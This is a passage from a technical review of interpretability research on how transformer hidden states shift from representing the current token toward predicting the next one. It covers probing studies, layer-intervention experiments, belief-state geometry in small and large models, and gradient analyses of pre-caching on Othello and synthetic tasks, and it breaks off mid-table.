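If the current token lingers in the residual stream and gets in the way of the prediction, turning it down should help. Lys and colleagues tested this by training 12-layer models with 150 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of web text. They multiplied the old state by a number α before the layer's update was added to it:

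new state = α × old state + update

Setting α to 0 removed the old state completely and made training worse, so α stayed above 0. Weakening one layer at a time gave a consistent improvement only at the first layer. In another version, the model learned which layer to weaken, and it settled almost entirely on the last.

| Benchmark | Score of the ordinary model | Gain from weakening one fixed layer | Gain from the learned choice |
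|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText | 28.46 | +0.16 | +0.29 |
| LAMBADA | 32.99 | +0.39 | +0.53 |
| OpenWebText | 34.74 | +0.10 | +0.76 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 38.87 | +0.11 | +0.32 |

The learned version gained between 0.29 and 0.76 points. Differences this small can arise from the random starting weights alone, although all four were gains. It is also unclear whether the current token was the problem. In the first layer, the old state is the embedding, so reducing it weakens the current token. But by the last layer, the old state also holds everything the earlier layers have added, so reducing it also weakens the context and any prediction of the next token already formed. Neither layer is near the depth of Gemma's crossover, though the crossover may come at a different depth in a 12-layer model.

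*The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) proposes a larger change, giving the two roles separate positions. A special learned token, "predict", follows each word, so the model reads "the cat sat" as "the", "predict", "cat", "predict", "sat", "predict". The loss applies only at the "predict" positions. Beyond a short window, later positions can attend only to the states at the real words. The state at "cat" therefore never has to become a prediction of "sat", and training can shape it entirely for the positions that attend to it.

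### Four stages

We can also look for the turn by disturbing the layers. Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. The models kept 72% to 95% of their accuracy on the top prediction. Most of the damage came from changes to the first and last few layers, and deleting the first layer was disastrous in every model. Swapping two neighbouring middle layers did less harm than deleting one. These layers therefore seem to work partly independently, since swapping layers 14 and 15 should do serious damage if layer 15 needed a result that only layer 14 could supply.

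Lad and colleagues combined these results with measurements on 16 models from five families and proposed four stages.

1. In the first layers, attention focuses on nearby tokens and joins the pieces of a word or name. In Pythia 2.8B, for example, one head in layer 2 carries information from a word's earlier pieces to its last piece.
2. The next layers build features of the meaning, with little progress towards the next token.
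3. From about the middle, layers turn these features into candidates for the next token.
4. The last layers sharpen the prediction by lowering the scores of unlikely tokens.

The evidence for the second stage comes from comparing probes with the logit lens. The researchers trained probes to judge whether a word such as "bank" had the same meaning in two sentences. Accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked near the middle and then fell. At the depth of that peak, the logit lens still spread its probability over many tokens. The word's meaning was therefore easy to read from the hidden states before the logit lens gave a confident next-token prediction.

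The third and fourth stages rest mainly on "prediction neurons", which strongly raise the scores of a few tokens, and "suppression neurons", which strongly lower them. A neuron here is one entry in the longer middle vector of a feed-forward layer. Prediction neurons started to appear around the middle of the network and were most common about 85% of the way through. Suppression neurons outnumbered them in the last few layers.

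To see whether prediction neurons work together, Lad and colleagues trained probes to predict whether the next token in a text would end in "-ing". Probes that used several of these neurons did better than probes that used one, and occasionally better than the model's own top prediction. In another test, running a block of five layers twice made the final prediction more confident if the block came from the second half of the network.

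Counting these neurons has the same limitation as the logit lens, because the researchers identified them through the unembedding. If a layer in the first half wrote a next-token guess in other coordinates, the count would miss it. The deletion and swapping results avoid this problem, but they locate only the fragile layers at each end, not the change in the middle. Lad and colleagues note that the boundaries between stages are approximate, that one layer may belong to several stages and that individual tokens may follow different paths.

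### A change halfway through

The evidence in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* for a change near the middle depends less on the unembedding. Most of it comes from running Llama 3.1 70B on ten school mathematics problems. Csordás, Manning and Potts measured the cosine similarity between each layer's update and the residual stream it joins. An update partly erases what is in the stream when this value is negative, and reinforces it when the value is positive. The values were mostly positive near the start, then tended to be negative for the rest of the first half. Around the middle they turned positive, and updates also became smaller relative to the stream, except in the last few layers.

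The measure can't show whether a layer writes new features while erasing old ones, so the researchers tested directly which layers later positions depend on. They skipped one layer at a chosen position and all earlier positions, then measured how much the updates changed at the positions that followed. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model had clear effects, but skipping one in the second half had almost none, apart from a few layers at the very top. This near-absence of effects is stronger evidence than an average near zero would be, because the researchers recorded the largest change at any position. Still, the test used only ten problems of one type and could easily have missed a use that arises only in other kinds of text.

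The same late layers mattered as much as early ones for the prediction at the current position. The logit lens's output also began to approach the model's final output at about the depth where the effect on later positions faded. So in this model, the hidden state seems to turn towards the next token at about the depth where it stops gaining information for later positions.

The layer where the turn happens depends on how the turn is defined. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025), a follow-up study, uses three definitions. One is the layer where the average cosine similarity turns positive. Another is the layer where the KL divergence between the logit lens and the final output falls below half its maximum. The third is the layer where the lens and the final output first share more than 30% of their top five tokens. Suppose the divergence at five successive layers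 is 10, 9, 8, 4 and 1, and the overlap is 0, 0, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The turn would then come at the fourth layer by the divergence definition and at the fifth by the overlap definition.

Larger differences come from measuring different things.

| Change | Models | Approximate depth |
|---|---|---|
| Updates begin to reinforce the stream | Llama 3.1 70B | 50% |
| Prediction neurons appear | 16 models | 50% |
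| The next token overtakes the current one in the logit lens | Gemma 2 2B | 65% |
| Prediction neurons are most common | 16 models | 85% |
| Jacobian-lens readouts become mostly next-token predictions | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92% |

These figures are compatible, because a network could start to assemble its prediction halfway through its layers, make it readable by two thirds of the way through, and keep other concepts prominent until the last few layers.

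### Do later positions still read the upper layers?

If states in the upper layers serve only their own predictions, replacing them at earlier positions shouldn't affect the answer to a question. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, tested this on four models with about 7 billion parameters each. For a question such as "What is the capital of Italy?", they changed in several ways what the upper layers at the last position could read from "Italy" and the other earlier tokens.

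- Freezing at layer 16 makes every higher layer read the earlier tokens' layer-16 states.
- Adding noise at layer 16 replaces those states with random vectors of the same length, or shuffles their entries, and lets the network continue from there.
- Skipping attention removes the attention step from all layers above a chosen one.

None of the models were trained further to adapt to these changes. The table gives the layer, out of 32, from which each change left accuracy about the same.

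| Task and model | Freezing | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals of 194 countries, three models | About 15 | 20 to 25 |
| One-digit sums, Llemma 7B | 16 | About 29 |
| Questions about a paragraph, Llama 2 7B | About 20 | 25 to 27 |
| Questions about a paragraph, Yi 6B | 25 | Never fully |
| Questions about a paragraph, Mistral 7B | 30 | Never fully |

When freezing does no harm, the upper layers may still read the earlier positions, but they don't need anything computed there above the chosen layer. When noise does no harm, the upper layers hardly need the earlier positions' states at all. The gap between the columns suggests a range of layers in which the last position still collects information that the earlier positions had finished computing in lower layers.

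On the capitals, most models went from near chance to much better over a few layers as the researchers moved the change upwards. The researchers also replaced the states at "Italy" with those at "France" from another prompt. When they did this below a certain layer, the models answered "Paris". After replacements in the top third of the network, the models still answered "Rome", presumably because the last position already held the necessary information.

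On summaries of news articles, Yi 6B matched its normal score under every change to its top layers. Llama 2 7B matched its normal score with freezing from about layer 20 but not with noise, and Mistral 7B never quite reached its normal score.

Skipping attention usually had effects similar to those of noise, except in arithmetic, where Llemma's accuracy fell to chance regardless of the layer at which skipping began. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz suggest that arithmetic requires attention in every layer because every token matters to the answer. That can't be the full explanation, since the same model did about as well as normal when random vectors replaced the earlier tokens' states in the top 10% of layers. Skipping attention also removes what a position's own state contributes to the attention update. In arithmetic, the model may depend on that contribution even in layers where it no longer needs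 the earlier tokens.

### Copying a name from an upper layer

Mistral and Yi needed the upper layers most for questions about a paragraph, which often require copying words from the text. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied copying on its own in Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers. In each prompt, the researchers gave the model a name, as in "Einstein is my friend", and then asked for it.

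To find out which layers do the copying, they let the model read the name in only one window of layers. For a window from layer 20 to 30, for example, the method has three steps.

1. Run the prompt with "Einstein" up to layer 20 and save the state at the name.
2. Run the same prompt with an unrelated token in place of the name, insert the saved state at layer 20, and save the state at the last position after layer 30.
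3. Run the prompt with the unrelated token again, insert that last state at layer 30 and let the model finish its answer.

The researchers also stopped the other words from attending to the name, so the last position couldn't get the name from them. They left out prompts on which the model failed under this restriction.

Windows of 8, 10 or 12 layers produced the name only when they were in the second half of the model. The results were best around layer 20 and near the end, and weak around layer 24. Blocking attention to the name in windows of eight layers did little harm in the first half and the most harm around layer 20 and near the end.

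These results show that later positions can use upper-layer states, and that those states still contain information about the current token. At "Einstein", where the next token is "is", the state in the second half of the network still identifies Einstein well enough for a later position to copy the name, whatever the logit lens would show there. A turn towards the next token therefore doesn't have to erase the current one. The results probably differ from those of the capitals test because a name needs no further processing once the model has found it, whereas the model still has to get from a country to its capital.

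The first half of the layers still matters for copying, though indirectly. When the words between the name and the answer couldn't attend to the name, the model gave another form of the name almost half the time, such as "George" for "Orwell". On two kinds of prompt, it often gave a wrong name or none at all. Restoring that attention in just layers 5 and 6 substantially improved exact copying on both. Yet the model could rarely recover the name from those words alone. Those words seem mostly to help the last position attend to the name, without storing it.

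### Predicting a word and representing a sentence

If hidden states turn towards the next token, they should become worse summaries of the text so far. *LLM-based Embeddings* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares hidden states with the values that attention heads average. In its example, one sentence is about a merger and another is about an operation, and both end in "done". Just before that word, similar words could come next in both sentences, so training can push their last-layer states together even though the sentences mean different things.

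A probe predicted the next token 15 to 20 percentage points more accurately from hidden states than from values. Values did better on 14 tasks that depend on the meaning of a text, such as search and grouping similar documents. With each kind of vector averaged over the same layers and all tokens, values scored about 52 on average and hidden states about 33, in both Llama 2 7B and Qwen3-8B.

They also cut long documents in two and tried to match each beginning with its ending. Matching with values improved with depth. Matching with hidden states worked well only in the earliest layers, then got much worse and recovered only partly. We would expect this if the hidden state's most prominent content shifts from the text as a whole towards the next token.

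But values can't contain anything that the hidden state lacks, because each value is the normalised hidden state multiplied by a matrix. They can only make some of its content more prominent. Suppose the states for two sentences are (10, 1) and (10, −1), where the first number reflects a shared next-token prediction and the second reflects the meaning. Their cosine similarity is 0.98, so the sentences look almost identical. A value matrix that keeps only the second number gives 1 and −1, which point in opposite directions.

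Hidden states therefore score low because their meaning is harder to see, although it is still there. Scores also depend on the averaging method. A weighted average of last-layer states raised Llama 2's score to 40 but gave Qwen3 only 28.

### What survives in the last layer

In principle, hidden states preserve all the information in the preceding text. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that different texts lead to different hidden states, both at the start of training and after it. In billions of comparisons on six models, they found no two texts that shared a hidden state, and they built an algorithm that reconstructs the exact input from hidden states. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), which works with the last layer of GPT-2, points out that the remaining difficulty is recovering the text efficiently.

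So the hidden state may still contain information about the current token even when that token no longer decodes. But the proof requires only that states differ, even by a tiny amount. If "cat" and "dog" led to states of 0.30000 and 0.30001, an exact algorithm could tell them apart, but the next layer would produce almost the same output for both.

In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) tested how much an ordinary probe can read from a model's final scores. They showed three vision-language models pictures of simple objects and asked questions that required a one-word answer, such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image?" They trained probes to recover details of the picture from hidden states and from different numbers of final scores. The results for Qwen3-VL-8B were typical.

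| What the probe could read | Colour of the object | Size of the object | Average error in counting the other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 12% | 50% | 2.00 |
| The 2 highest scores | 14% | 56% | 1.78 |
| The 30 to 40 highest scores | 84% | 73% | 1.51 |
| Five times as many scores | 85% | 84% | 0.99 |
| The best layer's hidden state | 85% | 89% | 0.60 |

The probes can recover little beyond the answer from the two highest scores, which are for "yes" and "no". They can recover much more from a few dozen scores, although the others aren't needed to answer the question. The object's colour and size were easier to recover when the question named them, but the probes also recovered details that the question hadn't mentioned. Presumably the picture slightly raises the scores of words that describe it, even when none of them is a plausible answer.

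This fits Tirosh and colleagues' point that next-token probabilities alone retain much of the context. Fedzechkina and colleagues also hid all but the 20 highest scores for each question, to imitate what some companies let customers see. Probes on Qwen3-VL-8B still identified the object's colour 37% to 48% of the time.

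## Why models keep features that the next token does not need

Some of the extra information in a hidden state may be there only because nothing in training pushed the model to remove it. That explanation is harder to apply to a feature the model has to compute. If the next token alone shaped a hidden state, training would never reward the model for computing a feature the next token doesn't depend on, so such features should be missing or weak.

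### When a feature is useless for the next token

Rofin and colleagues count a feature as useless if an optimal predictor of the next token does not need it. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple process that shows how a feature can be useless in this sense. The process produces a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. An observer who starts watching partway through has to work out from the bits which of the three steps comes next.

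| Bits seen so far | Chance that the next bit is 1 | Chance that the bit after it is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Suppose a sequence repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. After "0, 1", the random bit must come next, and then a 0. After "1, 0", the sequence could be at either of two equally likely places in the cycle. If the 0 was the random bit, a 0 and a 1 follow. If the 1 was the random bit, a 1 and then a new random bit follow. After either pair, the next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so what a model can infer from the pair about its place in the cycle can't reduce the loss on that bit below 0.69. But one position later, a model that has read "0, 1" and a random bit can predict the 0 with certainty if it knows its place.

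Storing the place in the cycle at "0, 1" would be useful, but the model doesn't have to, because at the next position it can attend back to the same bits and work it out again. Shai and colleagues cite a theorem about recurrent networks, which read a text by updating one state at each token. To predict every next token as well as possible, such a network must keep all the information about the past that could help predict any future token. A transformer can reread the past, so the theorem doesn't determine what each of its states must hold. Storing a result may still help if recomputing it would take up attention heads or layers that the later position needs for something else.

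The definition applies to one prediction at a time, so a feature that is useless at one position can be essential at the next. It also refers to an optimal predictor. A feature that such a predictor would ignore may still help a real, imperfect model predict the next token, so finding one doesn't prove that the model learned it because it helps predict later tokens.

### Belief states in small transformers

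*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines a belief state as a summary of the text so far that predicts all later tokens as well as the full text does. For the three-step process, the probability of being at each step is enough. An observer starts with one third for each step. Seeing a 0 rules out the step that always produces a 1 and halves the weight of the random step, which produces a 0 only half the time. The remaining weights, 1/3 and 1/6, become 2/3 and 1/3 when scaled to add up to 1. The process then moves on, so the observer gives probability 2/3 to the fixed 1 coming next and 1/3 to the fixed 0.

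Shai and colleagues trained transformers on processes of this kind, using only next-token prediction. The models had four layers, 64 numbers in each hidden state and room for ten tokens. For every possible input, the researchers computed the correct belief *b* and recorded the hidden state *a*. They then used linear regression to find the matrix W and constant *c* that minimised the sum of

‖*b* − (W*a* + *c*)‖²

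One process, Mess3, has three hidden situations and three tokens. A belief about three situations can be plotted as a point in a triangle, and the beliefs that can arise in Mess3 form a fractal. The regression recovered nearly the same fractal from the last layer's states. A regression fitted on 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression mapped every state to the centre of the triangle, so the method doesn't produce a fractal from unrelated data.

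But Mess3 can't show that the model keeps more than the next token requires. Each belief in Mess3 has its own next-token probabilities, and a linear map converts one into the other. A state that held only a next-token prediction would produce the same fractal.

A process called Random-Random-XOR avoids this problem. It produces two random bits and then a third, which is 0 if the two match and 1 if they differ. An observer can hold 36 different beliefs about it, many of which give the same next-token prediction. Shai and colleagues measured how far apart the model's representations of pairs of beliefs were. These distances closely followed the distances between the beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and only loosely followed the distances between their next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The model therefore represented beliefs differently even when they gave the same next-token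 prediction.

The researchers found the full pattern only when they joined the states from all layers into one long vector, not in any single layer. It makes sense that the last layer lacks the full pattern, because its state serves only the next prediction. The lower layers are harder to interpret, because no part of the network reads every layer at once. Each layer might hold a part of the belief that later positions pick up at the layer above. However, the longer vector gives the regression several times as many numbers to fit with, and the paper describes the shuffling and the held-out test only for Mess3.

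Shai and colleagues also mention a hand-built transformer that predicts the XOR process perfectly, though its states don't represent the beliefs linearly. Perfect prediction therefore doesn't require the linear arrangement in the trained model, which reflects the kind of solution that training tends to find.

### Belief states in language models

These experiments covered only tiny processes, and they didn't test whether the models used the beliefs. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* addresses both limitations in six open models with up to 9 billion parameters. The researchers gave each model sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 processes, 30 of which they designed for the study. The models had to learn each process from the prompt alone.

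Predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. The researchers fitted probes on 1,000 of the last 5,000 positions and tested them on the other 4,000. At the best layer, R² was between 0.83 and 0.99 for every combination of model and process. They also checked how much of this fit the next-token probabilities could explain. The probes recovered information beyond those probabilities in the processes where beliefs contain it, roughly in line with the theory, but not in Mess3, where beliefs contain no such information.

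The researchers then changed the part of the state that the probes read. Predictions stayed about as good as in an ordinary run when they inserted a suitable belief, but became much worse when they inserted an unrelated one, so the models seem to use this part of the state. But an unrelated belief usually implies a different next-token prediction too, so the worse predictions don't show that the models use the information that the next token doesn't need.

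*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) uses text closer to ordinary language. The text depends on a hidden variable with eight values, and the current value limits what the next can be. A linear probe on a model trained on this text recovered an ideal observer's beliefs, with some noise. The probe also did fairly well on a control model trained on all eight values just as often, because the active value becomes obvious after enough words. R² was about 0.08 higher for the main model, which the researchers attribute to that model learning how one value leads to the next. Most of the probe's success therefore doesn't depend on learning those transitions.

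### Removing one training signal at a time

Belief-state experiments show that models keep such information, but not which part of training causes them to keep it. Rofin and colleagues investigated this using their split of the gradient into direct, pre-cached and shared parts. They designed two tasks in which the direct part, which comes from a state's own next-token prediction, can't help.

In the Majority task, a sequence starts with ten random tokens from a vocabulary of three. The next ten are copies of the most frequent of these, with ties broken at random. A running record of the most frequent token does not help predict the next token until the tenth token, where the model has to predict the first copy.

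In Conditioned Majority, the second half repeats the token that most often came right after "A". This takes two steps, much like those of an induction head. A first layer has to mark each token that follows an "A", and a second layer has to count the marked tokens. The mark doesn't help predict the next random token.

The researchers trained two-layer models in four ways. Myopic training blocks the pre-cached part. "Untied" training uses one set of weights for the random stretch and another for the rest, so the first set can't acquire a feature just because later positions need it. The fourth group had both restrictions. The table gives accuracy on the first token after the random stretch, averaged over ten random starts.

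| Task | Ordinary | Untied | Myopic | Myopic and untied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Conditioned Majority | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

In Majority, one attention head at the later position can find the most frequent of the ten tokens by averaging over them, so no earlier preparation is needed. Conditioned Majority requires preparation because a two-layer model doesn't have enough layers to both mark the tokens and count them at the later position. The first layer learns to mark the tokens only if it gets a training signal from the loss at the later position.

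Probes for the running majority and for "the previous token was A" did worst in the models with both restrictions, as expected if the direct part of the gradient does not train the model to compute these features. Lifting either restriction made the features easier to read. In Majority, ordinary models computed the running majority during the random stretch even though they could have waited. The researchers traced this mainly to the shared part of the gradient. The same weights run at every position, so a model that learns to find the most frequent token when it needs to will also find it earlier.

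For Conditioned Majority, the pre-cached part was clearly responsible in the untied models. No single part stood out in the ordinary models, which also did slightly worse on the task and the probes. Rofin and colleagues suspect that the shared signal led the ordinary models to learn a less robust shortcut instead of the expected two-step solution.

### Othello squares that do not affect the next move

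Othello has the same structure on a larger scale. A disc that doesn't affect which moves are legal now may affect which are legal later. Rofin and colleagues trained a six-layer OthelloGPT on about five million games of random legal moves. For each position, they called an occupied square useful if changing the colour of its disc would change the set of legal next moves, and useless otherwise.

Linear probes read the useful squares more accurately than the useless ones at every layer, and the gap grew with depth, as we would expect if upper layers focus increasingly on predicting the next token. To find out why the probes could read the useless squares at all, the researchers measured how much each part of the gradient had contributed.

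They first trained the model and fitted a probe for each square. Then they trained it again from the same starting weights, with the same data in the same order. At each step, they compared the feature's value in the unfinished model with its value in the finished one:

mismatch = ½ × (current value − final value)²

Suppose the final value is 1 and the current value is 0, so the mismatch is 0.5. If the direct part of an update raises the value to 0.2, the mismatch falls to 0.32, and the direct part gets credit for the improvement. The researchers estimated this credit from gradients and added it up over the whole run. The total is positive if a part of the gradient pushed the feature towards its final form and negative if it pushed the feature away. The table gives the 95% confidence intervals.

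| Part of the gradient | Useful squares | Useless squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

If a part's interval includes zero, that part may not have helped. The direct part clearly helped with useful squares, but there is no sign that it helped with useless ones. The intervals of the other two parts are entirely above zero for useless squares. Those two parts explain why the model represents useless squares, and the lack of clear help from the direct part explains why it represents them less well.

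The middle of the interval for useless squares is about 6.4 for the shared part and 1.8 for the pre-cached part. So most of the push towards representing a useless square came from weights that the model also uses elsewhere, including at points in the game where the same square affects the legal moves, rather than from later predictions that read that particular state. But the shared part covers every path that avoids the chosen state, so it also includes preparation that the model learned at other positions and isn't purely a by-product of next-token prediction.

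These numbers come from a single training run, on the 16 central squares and every fourth move, so the intervals don't measure how much the results would change with different starting weights. Results for individual squares were also noisy and changed during the game. A myopic version of the model was less stable in training and predicted moves less well, and probes recovered much less of the board from it. Preparation may therefore matter more than its small direct credit suggests, although a model that predicts moves less well would probably represent the board worse for other reasons too.

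### Boards that the model treats alike

A probe can find a square's colour even if the model makes little use of it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) instead studied how a trained model learns a new task. They randomly labelled each Othello board 0 or 1, then fine-tuned the model on 100 games, each paired with the label of the board it led to. They then looked at the labels the model predicted for other games, and repeated the process with 100 different sets of labels.

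If the model relies on the board, two games that lead to the same board should always get the same answer. Games that lead to different boards should often get different answers, since their labels are independent. Vafa and colleagues scored how well the model separated different boards, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The transformer scored 0.625 on pairs of boards with different legal moves and 0.458 on pairs with the same legal moves. The four other kinds of network they tested showed the same pattern, so it isn't specific to transformers.

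In a related experiment, models fine-tuned to write out the whole board often produced boards with some wrong squares but exactly the right legal moves. The models had recovered enough of the board to predict the next move, and their mistakes were mostly in squares that didn't affect it.

In a simpler task, a walker moves left or right, or stays still, on a line of five places. Every move is legal in the three middle places, but not at the ends. A model that merged the middle places would still predict the next legal moves perfectly at each of them, but it would lose information about which later moves are legal. A walker in the second place can step left only once before reaching the end, while a walker in the fourth can do so three times. The transformer didn't merge the middle places entirely, though it separated places with the same legal moves somewhat less well (0.626) than places with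 different ones (0.710). Its top prediction was always a legal move.

The Othello results are compatible with the probe results because the two methods test different things. A linear probe gets many labelled examples of one square and can detect it even when it is weakly represented. A model fine-tuned on 100 examples of an arbitrary rule will tend to rely on whatever is most prominent in its states. Rofin and colleagues argue that their gradient results explain both findings. Useful squares become prominent, in their account, because they get the extra direct signal, while the other signals are enough to keep useless squares readable.

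Another result from Vafa and colleagues suggests that the merging is partial. They fine-tuned transformers to predict which colour had more discs, which can depend on discs that don't affect the next move. A transformer first trained to predict moves reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights. Next-token training must have left the first transformer with a good deal of information about the rest of the board, or with features that let it quickly learn to compute that information.

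### A rule tested in advance

It is easy to explain after the fact why a model kept a feature. In June 2026, a researcher published a small study that tried to avoid such explanations by stating a rule and making predictions in advance. The rule was that a hidden state contains a feature only if predicting the next token requires it. The study covered seven kinds of data, including Othello, Bach's music, city routes and flight records, with transformers of 0.27 million to 13 million parameters. For two of the seven, mazes and web server logs, the researcher committed numerical predictions to a public repository before training the models.

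The maze model had to continue a path through an 8-by-8 grid. The next step depends on the current cell and the goal, so the rule implied that late states shouldn't contain the starting cell. The researcher compared probes on the trained model with probes on an untrained one, and counted the starting cell as absent if the gap in scores was 0.10 or less. The trained model scored 0.20 and the untrained one 0.05, a gap of about 0.15, so the rule failed. It also failed in the other direction, because the states lacked a distance that the rule implied they should contain.

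The researcher then weakened the rule by adding "carry-through", the idea that attention copies tokens from distinctive places in the input, such as the start of a maze, into later states whether or not they are useful. Under the weakened rule, a feature that the model has to compute partway through should still be absent if the next token doesn't require it.

The researcher tested both halves of the new rule on server logs. Under the rule, the size of the first request in a session should have carried through, and it did, with a gap of 0.168. A running count of large responses should have been absent, because the model would have to add it up, but the gap was 0.29. Position could explain part of this gap, since the count tends to rise during a session and a trained model tracks position better than an untrained one. But after the researcher controlled for position, the gap was still 0.22,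 over twice the limit.

Both failures are evidence against the strict claim that models keep only what they need to predict the next token, but either feature may have helped with that. In real server logs, a session with many large responses may be more likely to produce another, so the count could help predict the next token. The starting cell of the maze is less likely to help, but an imperfect model might use it to avoid turning back.

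Carry-through can't explain the trained model's higher score through architecture alone, because an untrained transformer also has attention and a residual stream. Training must have strengthened the copying, but the study doesn't identify which training signal did so.

The researcher gives carry-through only about a 40% chance of surviving the next serious attempt to refute it, and gives a similar chance to the criticism that it merely restates what the residual stream does. An AI model wrote much of the code, and no one directly checked that the models' next steps were valid for the mazes and server logs. The researcher doesn't claim that the results extend to large language models.

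### Two jobs for one state

If a hidden state holds both a prediction and information for later positions, the two may compete for the same dimensions and weights. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* tests this by adding a "predict" position after each token, as described in the last section. The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 53 million to 1.7 billion parameters, on the same text. The separated version had a lower loss than a standard transformer at every size, and the gap grew from 0.042 to 0.068.

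Some of this gain comes from the extra positions, which give the model more computation per token. To measure that effect, the researchers trained another version with the same extra positions, in which the added position can both make the prediction and store information for later.

| Model with 1.7 billion parameters | Loss on new text |
|---|---|
| Standard | 2.458 |
| Extra positions, both jobs together | 2.410 |
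| Extra positions, jobs separated | 2.390 |

At this size, the extra positions account for 0.048 of the improvement, and separating the two jobs accounts for the other 0.020. The gain from separating the jobs was about the same at all five sizes, so the growth in the total advantage came from the extra computation. Most comparisons used one training run each, but the researchers repeated the 131-million-parameter comparison with three random starts, on half as much text, and the separated version was reliably better. Sharing a state between the two jobs seems to make predictions only slightly worse, which may be why ordinary training can keep so much in a state that its own prediction doesn't need.

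## Whether hidden states prepare for later tokens or help them by accident

A single hidden state can reveal several of the tokens a model is about to write. Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Future Lens* using GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", GPT-J continues with "New York City". The researchers asked whether the state at "in" already contains information about "York" and "City" as well as "New". If it does, training may have taught the model to store what later positions will need, or the information may be there only because it helps to predict "New".

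### Three ways to read a later token

In the first method, the researchers fitted a linear map for each layer to estimate the last-layer state at "New" from that layer's state at "in". The unembedding then decoded this estimate, ideally to "York". Another version of the map predicted vocabulary scores directly and did about as well.

The second method is an intervention. The researchers copied the state at "in" into the last position of an unrelated prompt, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", and let the model continue. To test for "York", they added "New" to the prompt, so the model had to supply only the next token.

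The third method makes the same transplant but replaces the words of the prompt with ten vectors. For each layer, the researchers trained these vectors to bring the model's prediction after "New" as close as possible to its prediction in the original text. The vectors are the same for every text, so they can't contain "York", but they can help the model use the information in the transplanted state.

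At layer 14, where they worked best, the learned prompts recovered GPT-J's own choice for the token after next more than 48% of the time, compared with about 25% for the linear maps and about 20% for the fixed prompts. The transplants come with the correct next token, so some of their success doesn't depend on the hidden state. For example, "York" is a good guess after "New" in any text. A bigram baseline, which predicts from counts of adjacent tokens, got 20.1%. The learned prompts did far better, so the hidden state must contribute a good deal.

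The 48% probably overstates what a typical state contains, because Pal and colleagues tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. Accuracy also rose with the model's confidence in its next token, from 26% when confidence was below 30% to 95% when it was above 90%. Names that span several tokens don't explain the result, since accuracy on them was slightly below average, at 44%.

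### At what depth the later tokens appear

Accuracy for the next token was highest at the last layer, but with learned prompts, accuracy for later tokens was highest in the middle layers. This fits the view that middle layers hold information for later use. However, the method makes some decline in later-token accuracy unavoidable near the last layer. The model predicts "York" at the position of "New", and that position can use the transplanted state only by attending to it in a higher layer. Only one higher layer remains after a transplant at layer 27, and none remain after a transplant at layer 28.

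Other methods find later tokens closer to the last layer. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much information hidden states share with the states from which the model predicts its next tokens. The last layer was the most informative about both the immediate state and later ones. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026), two models generated lists of random samples separated by commas. At the samples themselves, the early and middle layers mostly reflected the current token. Information about later tokens appeared only in the later layers, and it fell steeply for tokens further ahead. So later tokens can be read from a single state, but the layer where they are easiest to read depends on the task and the method.

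### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Wu and colleagues named the two explanations for this look-ahead. According to the pre-caching hypothesis, the model computes some things at one position because later positions will use them, even if the results don't help predict the next token. The best argument for it is that a later position has only a fixed number of layers in which to combine everything it needs, so it can do more if earlier positions have already looked up facts and marked names. If the hypothesis is right, myopic training, which blocks the gradient from later losses, should noticeably raise the loss, especially at positions with a lot of text before them.

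The breadcrumbs hypothesis is that the features most useful for predicting the next token are also the most useful for predicting later ones. There is good reason to expect this, because much of what makes a next token predictable lasts for many tokens, such as the topic, the subject of the sentence and the writer's style. To predict "New" after "Madison Square Garden is located in", a model has to identify the answer as New York City, and the same information predicts "York". Later positions can learn to use the features already computed at earlier ones. If the hypothesis is right, blocking the gradient should make predictions only slightly worse, and features that help with later tokens should also help with the next one.

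Myopic training can't completely settle whether hidden states prepare for later tokens or help them by accident, because it doesn't remove circuit sharing. A feature can still appear at one position because the same weights learned it for another. If myopic training hurts performance only slightly, the model can do without preparation, but some features that later positions use may still not have helped predict the next token where they appeared.

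### Tasks that require preparation

Wu and colleagues first built a task that should be very hard without pre-caching. At each position, the model receives a random number x and a coin flip. It usually has to return x, but with probability p it has to return the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. A two-layer transformer can do this in two steps.

1. In layer 1, every position computes sin(10x) for its own number.
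2. In layer 2, a position attends to the previous ten and adds up their results.

The first step never helps at its own position, because the answer there is either x or a sum over earlier numbers. A model that skips it has to collect ten raw numbers in layer 2 and compute ten sines in the single feed-forward layer that remains. The table gives the losses, divided by p to make them comparable; always answering zero would give a loss of 1.26.

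| Chance that the model needs the sum | Ordinary training | Myopic training |
|---|---|---|
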